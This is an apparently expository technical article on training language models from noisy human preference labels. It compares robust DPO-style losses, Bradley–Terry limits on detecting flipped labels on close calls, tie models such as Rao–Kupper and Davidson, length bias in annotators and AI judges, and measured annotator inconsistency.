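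Liang and colleagues argue that their added term makes the filter more accurate. They show that the DPO loss can be unreliable on close pairs. If 30% of labels flip and 60% of people prefer the better response in each of two pairs, the DPO loss is guaranteed to rank a clean label above a flipped one only when the model is within four percentage points of its final probabilities. The added term allows 50 points, but its final probabilities are always 0 or 1, so being within 50 points means only that the model already favours the right response.

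Hölder-DPO replaces the divergence behind the DPO loss with one that is less sensitive to contamination. Fujisawa and colleagues train with the following loss on each pair, where γ controls how strongly the method discounts unlikely labels:

loss = −(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ + γ · σ(m)^(1+γ)

They don't give the training weight for this version of the loss, but it follows in two steps. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)·σ(−m), so

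−dL/dm = γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m) − γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^(1+γ) · σ(−m)

Taking out the common factor leaves 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m). The weight is therefore

weight = γ(1 + γ) · σ(m)^γ · σ(−m)²

At the default γ = 2, this is 6 · σ(m)² · σ(−m)². It is largest at a margin of 0 and falls to about 3% of that maximum at −3 and +3.

The paper's influence-function theorem has a different weight, σ(m)^γ · σ(−m), which peaks at a margin of about 0.7 when γ = 2. This weight comes from the exact loss, whose second term sums over all possible data and doesn't depend on which pairs are in the dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues can't compute that sum for a language model, so they approximate it with an average over the training pairs, which multiplies the weight by another σ(−m). Strongly contradicted labels lose their influence in both versions, but close calls have the largest weight only in the approximation,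 which is the version used in training.

### Separate decisions for each pair

A loss that depends only on the margin gives a contradicted label less influence but cannot use it. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO can use such a label by reversing it.

In RW-DPO, a pair with reliability weight w has its observed label with probability w·σ(m) + (1 − w)·σ(−m). The weight on the training step is σ(−m) when w = 1 and −σ(m) when w = 0. Luo and colleagues estimate w together with the model, and charge a penalty for departing from full reliability. With u = −log w, the penalty is

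λu − u²/(2a) if u ≤ aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The first loss of reliability is the most expensive. Once u reaches aλ, further loss is free, so the method can reverse a label completely at a finite price. It estimates w from a standardised margin z, the model margin divided by a robust measure of the spread of all margins. If z is negative, the update is

new w = v(1 − t) / [ 2|t| · (1 + v) ], or 1 if that is larger, with t = tanh(z/2) and v = λ + (log w)/a

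where v is the current price of losing reliability. If v is zero or less, w drops to 0. If z is positive, w is 1.

Suppose the method is set to lower w only when a pair's standardised margin z is below −1, and to reverse the label once w falls below one half. A pair that stays at z = −3 starts with w = 1, drops to 0.67 after one pass and 0.44 after two, and has its label reversed on the third. A near-tie at z = −0.5 keeps w = 1 throughout and trains exactly as in DPO.

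Luo and colleagues prove that RW-DPO finds the right direction and identifies flipped labels on sufficiently clear pairs, even when a fixed share of labels is wrong. Their proof covers a model that is linear in a fixed set of features, not a language model. It also assumes that reward gaps widen as the dataset grows and that the initial fit already points in the right direction.

PLC-DPO divides each pair among three states, called clean, flip and tie. It standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation, and then scores the states:

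clean: log(prior) + z/τ₁

flip: log(prior) − z/τ₁

tie: log(prior) − |z|/τ₂

Each state has its own prior, and τ₁ and τ₂ control how quickly the scores respond to the margin. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The pair's loss is the weighted average of three losses: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flip and log(1 + exp(|m|)) for tie.

The tie loss equals whichever of the other two losses is larger, so it always pushes the margin towards 0. The push is strongest for large margins, but even near 0 it never drops below half its maximum strength. When the margin is negative, the tie loss is identical to the DPO loss. So if PLC-DPO classes a contradicted pair as a tie, training pushes the model towards the label as hard as plain DPO would until the margin reaches 0.

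The tie state's share also depends heavily on its prior. At z = 0 the three scores equal their log priors, and as z moves away from 0, the tie score falls while either the clean or the flip score rises. With equal priors, tie therefore never has the largest share. If the prior is one half for tie and a quarter for each of the other two, and τ₁ and τ₂ are both 1, tie has the largest share only when the margin is within 0.35 standard deviations of the average. Luo and colleagues note that PLC-DPO has no theoretical guarantee.

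### Contradicted labels and near-ties need different treatment

The table compares the weights. The rows for IPO, ROPO, Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO are scaled to 0.50 at a margin of 0, because the learning rate can compensate for the overall scale of a loss. The last column divides the weight of a contradicted label by the weight of a pair on which the model is undecided, so it doesn't depend on scale.

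| Loss | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin +3 | Weight at −3 ÷ weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| cDPO, c = 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 2.1 |
| rDPO, c = 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| IPO | 3.50 | 0.50 | −2.50 | 7.0 |
| Exact likelihood, c = 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
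| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| RW-DPO, trusted pair | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| RW-DPO, reversed pair | −0.05 | never reversed | never reversed | – |
| PLC-DPO, clean state | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| PLC-DPO, flip state | −0.05 | −0.50 | −0.95 | – |
| PLC-DPO, tie state | 0.95 | ±0.50 | −0.95 | – |

A loss that suppresses contradicted labels can also increase the relative weight of near-ties. DPO gives a label contradicted at a margin of −3 about twice the weight of an undecided pair, whereas Hölder-DPO gives the undecided pair about 30 times the weight of the contradicted one. A developer who adopts Hölder-DPO to reduce the influence of close calls will therefore increase it. Of the losses in the table, only PLC-DPO has a component designed specifically for pairs without a clear winner, its tie state, and it relies on the model's margin to find them.

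More weight on close calls doesn't guarantee that the model learns how close they are. The rows for Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO have equal weights at −3 and +3, which is characteristic of a symmetric loss, where a pair's loss under its label and its loss under the reversed label always add up to the same constant. With a symmetric loss, random label flips at any rate below one half weaken the average push on a pair but never change its direction.

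A symmetric loss exaggerates weak preferences. If 55% of people prefer A to B, the labels for A and B balance under DPO at a margin of 0.2, which is the true reward gap. Under a symmetric loss, both kinds of label have the same weight at every margin, so the majority labels always have the larger total effect and the margin keeps growing. Liang and colleagues prove this for the term that ROPO adds to DPO. Its best fit gives a probability of 1 to the response the majority prefers, whether the majority is 55% or 95%. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 has the same best fit, because minimising its loss is equivalent to minimising ROPO's added term, the average of σ(−m).

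Hölder-DPO's training loss has this problem at its default setting, but not at every setting. With γ = 1 it reduces to the squared error (1 − σ(m))², the criterion of Chi and Scott, and the pushes from opposing labels cancel out when the margin equals the true gap. With γ = 1.5 they cancel out at twice the true gap, and with γ = 2 they never do. Training may stop long before the model scores a close call as certain, because the net push on a 55–45 pair is only a tenth of the push on a unanimous one and fades as the margin grows. Even so, the target is wrong for anyone who wants the model to distinguish a slight improvement from a large one.

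### Which losses are redescending

Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO are not redescending. They start with a model fitted to clean data, add a tiny share of flipped labels, and compute the influence function. A loss is redescending if that influence falls to zero as the model's margin on the flipped labels goes to minus infinity.

Their argument for most of the losses is that the influence is proportional to the average gradient on the flipped pairs, so it depends on the weight at extreme negative margins. That weight tends to 1 for DPO, 1 − c for cDPO and (1 − c)/(1 − 2c) for rDPO, and it grows without limit for IPO. The misplaced sign in cDPO makes no difference here, since both versions tend to 1 − c. The theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the clean fit and that the gradients of the model's log-probabilities are bounded.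 The written proofs for the bounded losses only give an upper bound on the influence. For the influence to stay above zero, the gradients on the flipped pairs must also not cancel out.

The result for Dr. DPO is doubtful. Fujisawa and colleagues divide its weight by an average over the flipped pairs alone, so the weights of those pairs average 1 however unlikely their labels become. Wu and colleagues divide by an average over the whole dataset. If nearly all the data is clean, that average stays well above zero while the weight of an extreme flipped label approaches zero, so Dr. DPO is redescending under the same definition. With β′ = ½, its weight has the same shape as the one in Hölder-DPO's influence theorem at γ = 2. The exact likelihood for a known flip rate, which the theorem doesn't cover, is also redescending.

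An influence function describes a tiny amount of contamination. To cover datasets with many flips, Fujisawa and colleagues also assume that flipped labels lie in the tail of the clean model, meaning that a model fitted to clean data would give them almost no probability. This requires the average of σ(m)^γ over the flipped labels to be close to zero. At γ = 2, a flipped label contributes 0.002 to that average if the pair has a gap of 3, 0.07 if the gap is 1, and 0.20 if the gap is 0.2. The assumption is therefore reasonable for obvious mistakes but fails for wrong labels on close calls. Methods that use it to estimate the flip rate of a whole dataset have the same limit.

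They also say that they treat the majority view in the data as the target and minority views as noise. They consider this reasonable for removing toxic text or following instructions, but inappropriate where people are forming opinions or deliberating.

### When a model judges its own labels

All the methods that use margins to discount or reverse labels rely on the model being trained to identify unreliable labels, so they risk preserving or reinforcing its mistakes. Suppose early training data mostly rewards a confident tone, and the model learns to score confident answers higher. A later pair is correctly labelled in favour of a cautious answer, but the model's margin on it is −3. DPO would apply nearly its full correction. Hölder-DPO would apply almost none, so the mistake would remain. RW-DPO or PLC-DPO might reverse the label, and training would then strengthen the mistake and make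 similar labels look even less reliable.

The data alone can't always show whether the labels are correct. Luo and colleagues show that RW-DPO's likelihood doesn't change if one reverses every label and replaces every reliability weight w with 1 − w. A model that treats every label as correct can therefore fit as well as one that treats every label as reversed. They solve this by starting with an ordinary DPO fit, so that the model already favors the labeled preferences before the method treats any label as unreliable.

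PLC-DPO uses a warm-up for the same purpose. It trains with plain DPO at first, then gradually strengthens the correction. It also weakens the correction for pairs whose shares are spread evenly across the three states, and it blocks gradients through the shares so that the model can't lower its loss within a training step just by reclassifying a pair. These measures don't remove the feedback loop between steps, because each update changes the margins that determine the next shares. Cho and colleagues report that the classification still stayed stable in their tests.

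A warm-up works best when errors are random, because correct labels then outnumber wrong ones on every kind of pair. If annotators consistently favour a confident tone over accuracy, the initial DPO fit will learn that preference and treat the accurate labels as likely errors. A large model may also memorise flipped labels during a long warm-up. Their margins then become positive and they no longer look wrong, which statisticians would call masking.

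Margins grow during training, and they grow faster once the loss discounts the labels that limit them. With a fixed cut-off, RW-DPO would therefore flag a growing share of the data. To prevent this, it standardises the margins by dividing them by their spread, so that the cut-off scales with them.

PLC-DPO calculates z by subtracting the average margin from a pair's margin and dividing by the standard deviation, so a negative z means only that the pair's margin is below average. If the average is 2 and the standard deviation 1.5, a near-tie with a margin of 0.2 has a z of −1.2. With equal priors and τ₁ and τ₂ at 1, PLC-DPO assigns 85% of this pair to the flip state, even though the model mildly agrees with the label. Luo and colleagues avoid this by not subtracting the average, so z is negative only when the model disagrees with the label.

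Dividing by the spread can still exaggerate small disagreements. In a dataset made up mostly of close calls, the spread of the margins might be 0.1. A margin of −0.3 would then have a z of −3, and if it stayed there, RW-DPO would reverse the label under the settings in the earlier example. Yet under the model, that margin implies a 43% chance that an honest annotator would choose the original label.

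## How much a close call can reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry model, one label on a close call gives almost no evidence of whether that label is wrong, which is why developers struggle to clean errors out of close calls. The model also implies that thousands of such labels together can measure a slight preference precisely, and developers may lose that information if they drop them.

### Detecting one flipped label

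Suppose a developer knows that response A is better by a gap of d and wants to tell from one label whether someone flipped it. An honest label names A with probability σ(d), and a flipped label names A with probability σ(−d). If honest and flipped labels are equally common, the best rule is to trust a label for A and distrust a label for B. Luo and colleagues prove that even this rule errs with probability

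1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

The error rate is 50% when the gap between the two responses' scores is 0, 27% when it is 1, and 5% when it is 3. At each gap, it equals the Bradley–Terry probability of an upset, in which the lower-scoring response is preferred. A better algorithm can't lower this error rate, because an upset looks the same as a flipped label.

Flipped labels are rarer than honest ones in most datasets, so a label that favors the worse response is weaker evidence of a flip. If 10% of labels are flipped, about 31 of every 100 labels on pairs with a gap of 1 favor the worse response, and about 24 of those are honest and 7 are flipped. At a gap of 3, only about 14 favor the worse response, and 10 of those are flipped. At this flip rate, if the gap is below 2.2, a label favoring the worse response is more likely to be honest than flipped, so a developer who deletes such labels removes more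 good data than bad.

Finding every flipped label in a dataset is harder still. The best rule misjudges a pair with a large gap d with probability about exp(−d), so on n such pairs it makes about n · exp(−d) mistakes, which is less than one only when d exceeds log n. With 10,000 pairs, log n is 9.2. The best rule would misjudge about 470 of them if every gap were 3, about one if every gap were 9.2, and probably none if every gap were 12. Luo and colleagues show that, as the dataset grows, gaps slightly above log n are enough for exact recovery, but the chance of exact recovery falls to zero if a fixed share of pairs has gaps below any fixed limit. With 100 pairs at a gap of 3, the chance is under 1%.

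A gap of 9.2 means people would choose the same response 9,999 times in 10,000. Few of the comparisons that developers pay people to make are that obvious, so a method that cleans labels one at a time will always leave some flipped labels in place or remove some honest ones.

### Which response is better, and by how much

A label that is useless for detecting a flip can still be informative about the size of the gap. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the possible labels respond to a small change in the quantity someone wants to estimate. For the gap in one Bradley–Terry comparison it is

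I(g) = p(1 − p), with p = σ(g)

The information one comparison gives about the gap between two responses is greatest at a tie, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.045 at a gap of 3. Widening the gap from 0 to 1 raises the share of people choosing the better response from 50% to 73%, which is easy to notice in a large sample. Widening it from 3 to 4 raises that share only from 95% to 98%. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the analogy of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about the ability of either.

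Fisher information also limits how precise an estimate can be. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate from n labels can have a variance below 1/(n · I). Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, derive the bound for ranking many items at once. In their simulations with 400 items, the error of the usual Bradley–Terry fit was almost indistinguishable from the bound.

The table shows how the difficulty of each task changes with the gap. The fifth column gives the number of labels needed for a majority vote to favor the better response 95% of the time. The last column gives the number needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1.

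| Reward gap | People choosing the better response | Lowest error in detecting a flip | Fisher information per label | Labels to find the better response | Labels to measure the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | – | 400 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 45% | 0.248 | about 270 | 404 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.197 | 11 | 509 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.045 | 1 | about 2,200 |

When people clearly prefer one option in a pair, it takes few labels to find out which one, but many to measure how strong the preference is. For near-ties, ranking the options is the part that takes many labels. Calling close calls the "most informative" pairs, or the least, is therefore incomplete without specifying what the labels are meant to reveal.

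How strongly people prefer one outcome to another matters whenever a model has to weigh risks. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is reliably mediocre. Knowing that people prefer good to mediocre doesn't settle the choice, because a slight preference would favour the safe action and a strong one might justify the risk.

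A single choice reveals almost nothing about how large the difference between two options is. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analysed 31,854 trials in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Estimating that size requires either many choices, to measure how often people pick the worse option, or evidence outside the label, such as response time. In the same trials, the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times to rank each annotator's comparisons by strength, and in simulations their method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

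An even split doesn't always mean that the gap is small, either. Xing distinguishes pairs that are hard because the responses are close from pairs that are hard because the difference is hidden, such as a subtle factual error in a fluent answer. In this model the chance of choosing A is

σ(η + b · g)

where b measures how much attention the annotator gives to the difference and η is a default, such as favouring the first response. If b is 0.1, a gap of 2 produces the same 55–45 split as a gap of 0.2 under full attention. The Fisher information about the true gap is b² · p(1 − p), so each label here has a hundredth of the information that the split suggests. More labels of the same kind can't resolve the ambiguity, because they only ever measure b and g multiplied together. A developer who discards the pair as a near-tie loses an important difference, and one who trains on it as a tie teaches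 the model that the error doesn't matter.

### Near-ties between different kinds of response

When a reward model learns weights on shared features such as accuracy or brevity, the information in a label depends on how much the responses differ as well as on how evenly people split, as Shen and colleagues show. If one feature differs by x, a label's information about that feature's weight is

x² · p(1 − p)

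Two almost identical responses have an x close to zero, so the label reveals almost nothing even though people split evenly. If the weight is 1 and nothing else differs, the information is 0.01 at a gap of 0.2 and 0.20 at a gap of 1. It peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, where 92% of people agree, and falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend collecting labels on pairs with moderate gaps and varied features. Of the eight strategies they tested on two datasets and three language models, choosing pairs by Fisher information gave the best and most stable results.

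Near-ties are informative when the responses differ in ways that cancel out. Suppose accuracy and brevity both have a weight of 1, and response A is two units more accurate but two units less brief, so the gap is zero. If the weight on brevity is known, one label provides 1.0 units of information about the weight on accuracy, compared with 0.42 for a pair that differs by two units in accuracy alone. Dropping near-ties therefore loses little information when the responses are interchangeable, like two bakery names, and much more when each response is better in a different way.

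### Weak preferences add up

Suppose people slightly prefer answers that admit uncertainty, choosing them 55% of the time over equally good answers that don't. In any one pair this preference is invisible, since the label is barely better than a coin toss. Now suppose a dataset has 10,000 such pairs. Chance alone would give 5,000 choices for the candid answer, with a standard error of

√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50

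The expected number is 5,500, which is ten standard errors above chance.

Random flips weaken this evidence but don't eliminate it. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the candid answer wins 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 53% of the time, or 5,300 of 10,000 choices, which is still six standard errors above chance. A flip rate of c multiplies the excess over 50% by 1 − 2c, so restoring the original strength of evidence takes 1/(1 − 2c)² times as many pairs. At 20%, that is about 27,800 pairs. The developer couldn't identify the 2,000 flipped labels in the original dataset, but could still learn which way people lean. The flips do make the preference look weaker, because a 53% share corresponds to a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.2.

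Filtering these pairs out as near-ties would remove all the evidence. Keeping a random half would leave about seven standard errors, or a little over four with the flips.

Pooling works only if the pairs have something in common that the model can detect. A model couldn't learn to predict people's choices from ten thousand pairs of bakery names if no feature of the names affected those choices. A large model might also memorise individual labels instead of learning the shared feature, and we can't tell from this calculation which will happen.

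### Errors that point the same way

Label flips that depend on the content of the responses are more dangerous than random ones. Luo and colleagues explain that if flips are random and the features are spread evenly in all directions, an ordinary DPO fit should shrink but keep its direction. If the flips depend on the features, even a minority of flipped labels can pull the fit towards the wrong preference.

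Suppose annotators tend to choose the longer answer when they are unsure, and this habit alone would give the longer answer 55% of choices, as strong an effect as the preference for candour. If the candid answer is always the shorter one, the two effects cancel and choices split evenly, however many pairs the developer collects. If the habit alone would give the longer answer 60%, the candid answer wins only 45% of the time. Across 10,000 pairs, that is ten standard errors from an even split, in the wrong direction. If the candid answer is always the longer one, a 55% habit would give it 55% of choices even if nobody cared about candour.

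Automated judges show such a habit most clearly on close calls. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, examined cases where human annotators called a tie but the judge picked a winner. The judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of them, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Across 10,000 pairs, that share would be 37 standard errors from chance, nearly four times as far as the preference for candour. *AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar bias in every model it tested on spoken responses that people had rated as equal. The bias barely changed the overall ranking of speech systems, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data, but that small share would not protect a developer trying to learn fine distinctions from the ties themselves.

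People also favour longer answers, sometimes over better ones. In the medical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, and preference was negatively associated with ratings of accuracy and harmlessness.

The remedy is to make length vary independently of the value in question. If the candid answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the effect of length largely averages out, and a model that includes length as a feature can estimate the effects of length and candor separately. This is hard to do after the fact. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which used answers written to preset quality levels, the longer answer was the better one in 99.3% of comparisons. People chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, which could reflect its quality, its length or both. Annotators judged some pairs again with the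 lengths reversed, but this couldn't separate the two, because longer answers may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an answer to a new length can change its quality.

A Bradley–Terry fit doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Xing shows that a preference for a familiar format, for example, becomes part of each response's score, and the model still fits the choices perfectly.

Pooling can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, where A is best, B second and C worst. People easily see that B beats C, but A's advantage over both is hard to notice. Suppose A beats each of the others in 60 of 100 choices, while B beats C in 88 of 100. A wins 120 times in total and B wins 128. When every pair has the same number of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks by total wins, so it puts B above A. The close calls are correct here, and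 the fit goes wrong because B's many wins in the easy comparison with C raise its score too much.

### Deleting upsets creates false certainty

At a gap of 1, deleting every upset makes a 73% preference look certain. Deleting only a share s of the upsets has a milder effect, raising the estimated gap by log(1/(1 − s)).

| Upsets deleted | Estimated gap | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 73% |
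| Half | 1.7 | 84% |
| 90% | 3.3 | 96% |
| All | no finite value | 100% |

The same happens at every gap in quality. Without any upsets, where the weaker response wins, a 55% preference looks the same as a 95% one, so the data no longer show which improvements are slight and which are large.

The problem can also affect whole groups of items. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, use a condition that Ford found in 1957. If the items can be split into two groups so that items in the first won every comparison with items in the second, the fitted probability of those wins is 1 and the gap between the groups has no finite estimate. When all the labels fit a single ranking, every fitted probability is 1. A filter that removes every label contradicting the model's current ranking would leave such a dataset. In practice a developer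 stops training before the margins become infinite, but the size of the margins then depends on when training stopped, not on how often people disagreed.

Luo and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in their analysis of RW-DPO. Clear pairs show which features people value relative to one another, but only close calls show the overall scale of the preferences. If all the gaps in a dataset doubled, agreement on a pair that went from 5 to 10 would rise from 99.3% to 99.995%, which would take hundreds of labels to notice. On a pair that went from 0.5 to 1, it would rise from 62% to 73%. Exact ties don't help, since doubling a gap of zero changes nothing, so the useful pairs are those with a real difference on which people still sometimes disagree.

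A flipped label on a close call looks the same as an upset. Such flips make people look less consistent than they are, which biases any estimate of the scale even when close calls are kept. If all the flips fall on clear pairs and the close calls keep their full weight, Luo and colleagues can recover the fit that clean labels would have given. In datasets of moderate size, though, a threshold low enough to reverse the flips also discounts some genuine close calls.

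### Giving ties their own probability

Developers can avoid turning a near-tie into an arbitrary win by letting annotators record a tie. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for that answer, but statisticians extended it decades ago. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge notices a difference only above some threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(g − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−g − α)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. Davidson (1970) instead made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

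P(A wins) = exp(g/2) / S

P(B wins) = exp(−g/2) / S

P(tie) = 2ν / S, with S = exp(g/2) + exp(−g/2) + 2ν

Chen and colleagues, who built both models into DPO, assumed that two equally good responses tie half the time. This sets α to log 3 (about 1.1) and ν to 1, which gives the following probabilities.

| Gap | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
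| 1 | Rao–Kupper | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | Davidson | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | Rao–Kupper | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% |
| 3 | Davidson | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |

Excluding ties, Davidson's model gives the same odds as Bradley–Terry, which are 73 to 27 at a gap of 1. The Rao–Kupper model gives 81 to 19 at the same gap, because its threshold turns many potential upsets into ties.

A single tie label, unlike a single forced choice, is evidence about the size of the gap between two items. Under Rao–Kupper, a tie is more than four times as likely at a gap of 0 as at a gap of 3. Recording ties also removes noise if annotators would otherwise have chosen at random. In that case, under Davidson's model with ν = 1, counting each tie as half a win for each side gives the same average fit with half as many labels. Butler and Whelan consider half-wins adequate for estimating item strengths but not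 probabilities.

Forcing annotators to choose makes their preferences look weaker than they are. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves this for the Rao–Kupper model, assuming that annotators who see a tie choose at random. With the model's tie parameter α at log 3, a Bradley–Terry fit to the forced choices estimates a reward gap of 1 as 0.77 and a gap of 3 as 2.54. The paper proposes a correction for datasets without recorded ties, but the right correction depends on which model describes the annotators. Under Davidson's model with tie parameter ν = 1, forced choices halve every estimated gap, and it's impossible to tell which model applies from a dataset of only wins and losses.

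The assumption that annotators break ties at random is also doubtful. If they pick the longer response instead, as the judges in *PRIMEAPE* tended to, a forced choice adds a preference for length that a tie option would have kept out. But a tie option doesn't help when annotators miss a difference. An annotator who overlooks a factual error in one of two fluent answers may record a tie, and a model trained on that label will learn that the error doesn't matter.

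## How much human preference data is unreliable

Researchers can only estimate how many labels in a real dataset are flipped, because counting them would require knowing what each annotator actually preferred. They compare annotators with one another, ask the same person twice, or look for labels that differ from a model's. Their estimates range from about 1% to more than half, largely because they count different things.

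### Agreement between annotators

In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, two people gave the same answer on about 63% of comparisons when a tie counted as an answer, according to *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots. The figure rose to about 81% when the researchers left out every comparison that either person had called a tie. Much of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from close calls. *MindTailor* found the same pattern among three AI judges, whose agreement was 66% to 76% with ties and 82% to 91% without them.

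More recent figures depend heavily on the task. For *TaP* (2025), three PhD students labelled pairs of Chinese responses as a win for A, a win for B or a tie, and their agreement on 300 pairs approached 80%. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) used comparisons meant to have an objectively correct answer. Even so, three annotators gave identical labels on only 70 of 100 items, and all three differed on 5.

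Open-ended requests produce more disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 response pairs, and annotators often disagreed about which response was better. On some pairs, their labels were split almost evenly among all the available answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how a large preference dataset was built, reports that even trained annotators kept finding pairs too ambiguous or subjective to judge with confidence.

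Few datasets have 25 labels per pair, and with three it is hard to tell which pairs are close. If people are evenly split on a pair, three annotators will still all agree 25% of the time. That rises to 28% if 60% of people prefer one response, and to 73% if 90% do. A developer who treats unanimous pairs as clear will therefore include many near-ties.

An agreement rate also doesn't show why people disagree. If each annotator picks response A with probability p, two annotators agree with probability

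p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 81% corresponds to a p of about 0.89, and at least three different datasets would produce it:

- Every pair has an obvious winner, and each annotator clicks the wrong response 11% of the time.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but every pair has a reward gap of about 2.1, so 11% of honest labels are upsets.
- Everyone has firm opinions, and on every pair 11% of people hold the minority view.

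Although all three datasets have the same agreement rate, a developer would want to reverse the odd labels in the first, keep them in the second and perhaps model the minority separately in the third.

High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right either. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. AI judges can agree because they share a bias, such as the preference for longer answers found in *PRIMEAPE*.

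Averages over many labels can be much more stable than single labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how people react to advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated people's preferences about advert placement from each half. The split-half reliability was about 0.97, where 1 would mean the two halves always matched. This fits the earlier calculation that weak preferences become measurable when developers pool enough labels. But high split-half reliability doesn't rule out a bias that affects both halves equally.

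### The same person asked again

When the same person judges a pair twice, a changed answer can't come from differences between people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use stored information about a user, had ten participants repeat earlier comparisons after three days without seeing their first choices. They favoured the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons. Where they had originally called a response only "slightly better", they favoured it again in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), which implies a rate of 74% in the other 46.

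The sample is too small to show how unreliable slight preferences are. The 59% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 74%. Repeat agreement also understates the quality of a single label, because chance affects both choices. Someone who favours A 71% of the time will choose the same side twice only 59% of the time. So if all the slight preferences were equally firm, each label would match the person's usual preference about 71% of the time. The share would be lower if some preferences were firm and others were random. The researchers nevertheless tested their models only on the "much better" pairs, citing the low consistency of the rest.

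Carelessness probably doesn't fully explain such changes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and later rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They repeated their exact overall rating in only 16 of 24 cases. But they were evidently paying attention, because when the researchers slipped in pairs of identical responses as a check, annotators gave them the top score 46 times out of 48. These were ratings of similarity rather than preference, and repeating an exact rating is harder than choosing the same side again.

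Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistency on a larger scale and argued that many annotations may not reflect genuine preferences. They used two public datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, where people scored chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a prompt was. They searched for prompts with similar meanings that the same annotator had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

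| Dataset | Pairs of ratings on similar prompts | Inconsistent | Median annotator's inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

The two rates for PRISM are far apart, and the same paper reports a third from a robustness check, in which 55% of 43,933 pairs of ratings at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent. PRISM's rate can therefore be a fifth or more than half, depending on which pairs are counted.

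Many of these differences may also be reasonable. The search matched only prompts, so the responses could differ, and an annotator who scores two answers to the same question differently may prefer one of them. Of the 136 inconsistent cases in PRISM, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 also came from the same model. The PluriHarms figures rest on seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged four of those pairs to differ in harmfulness. In one pair, the first prompt asked how a named school records grades, and the second asked what personal details the school keeps about pupils. Annotators rated the second more harmful, as the researchers expected, with an average rating of 51 compared with 28 for the first. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the differences exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30.

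The strongest evidence is the 44 PRISM cases in which an annotator scored identical content differently. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the cases to "non-attitudes", in which the annotator has no real preference and answers only because the task requires it. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. One annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and later as evasive. The researchers inferred these explanations from the content. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the 44 don't show how often people contradict themselves on identical material.

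Dropping a non-attitude from the training data loses little because it resembles a near-tie between interchangeable responses, but a constructed preference may still lean one way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. They also expect preferences to be more stable when one response is clearly better, so the inconsistency in value-laden ratings may not extend to ordinary comparisons of quality.

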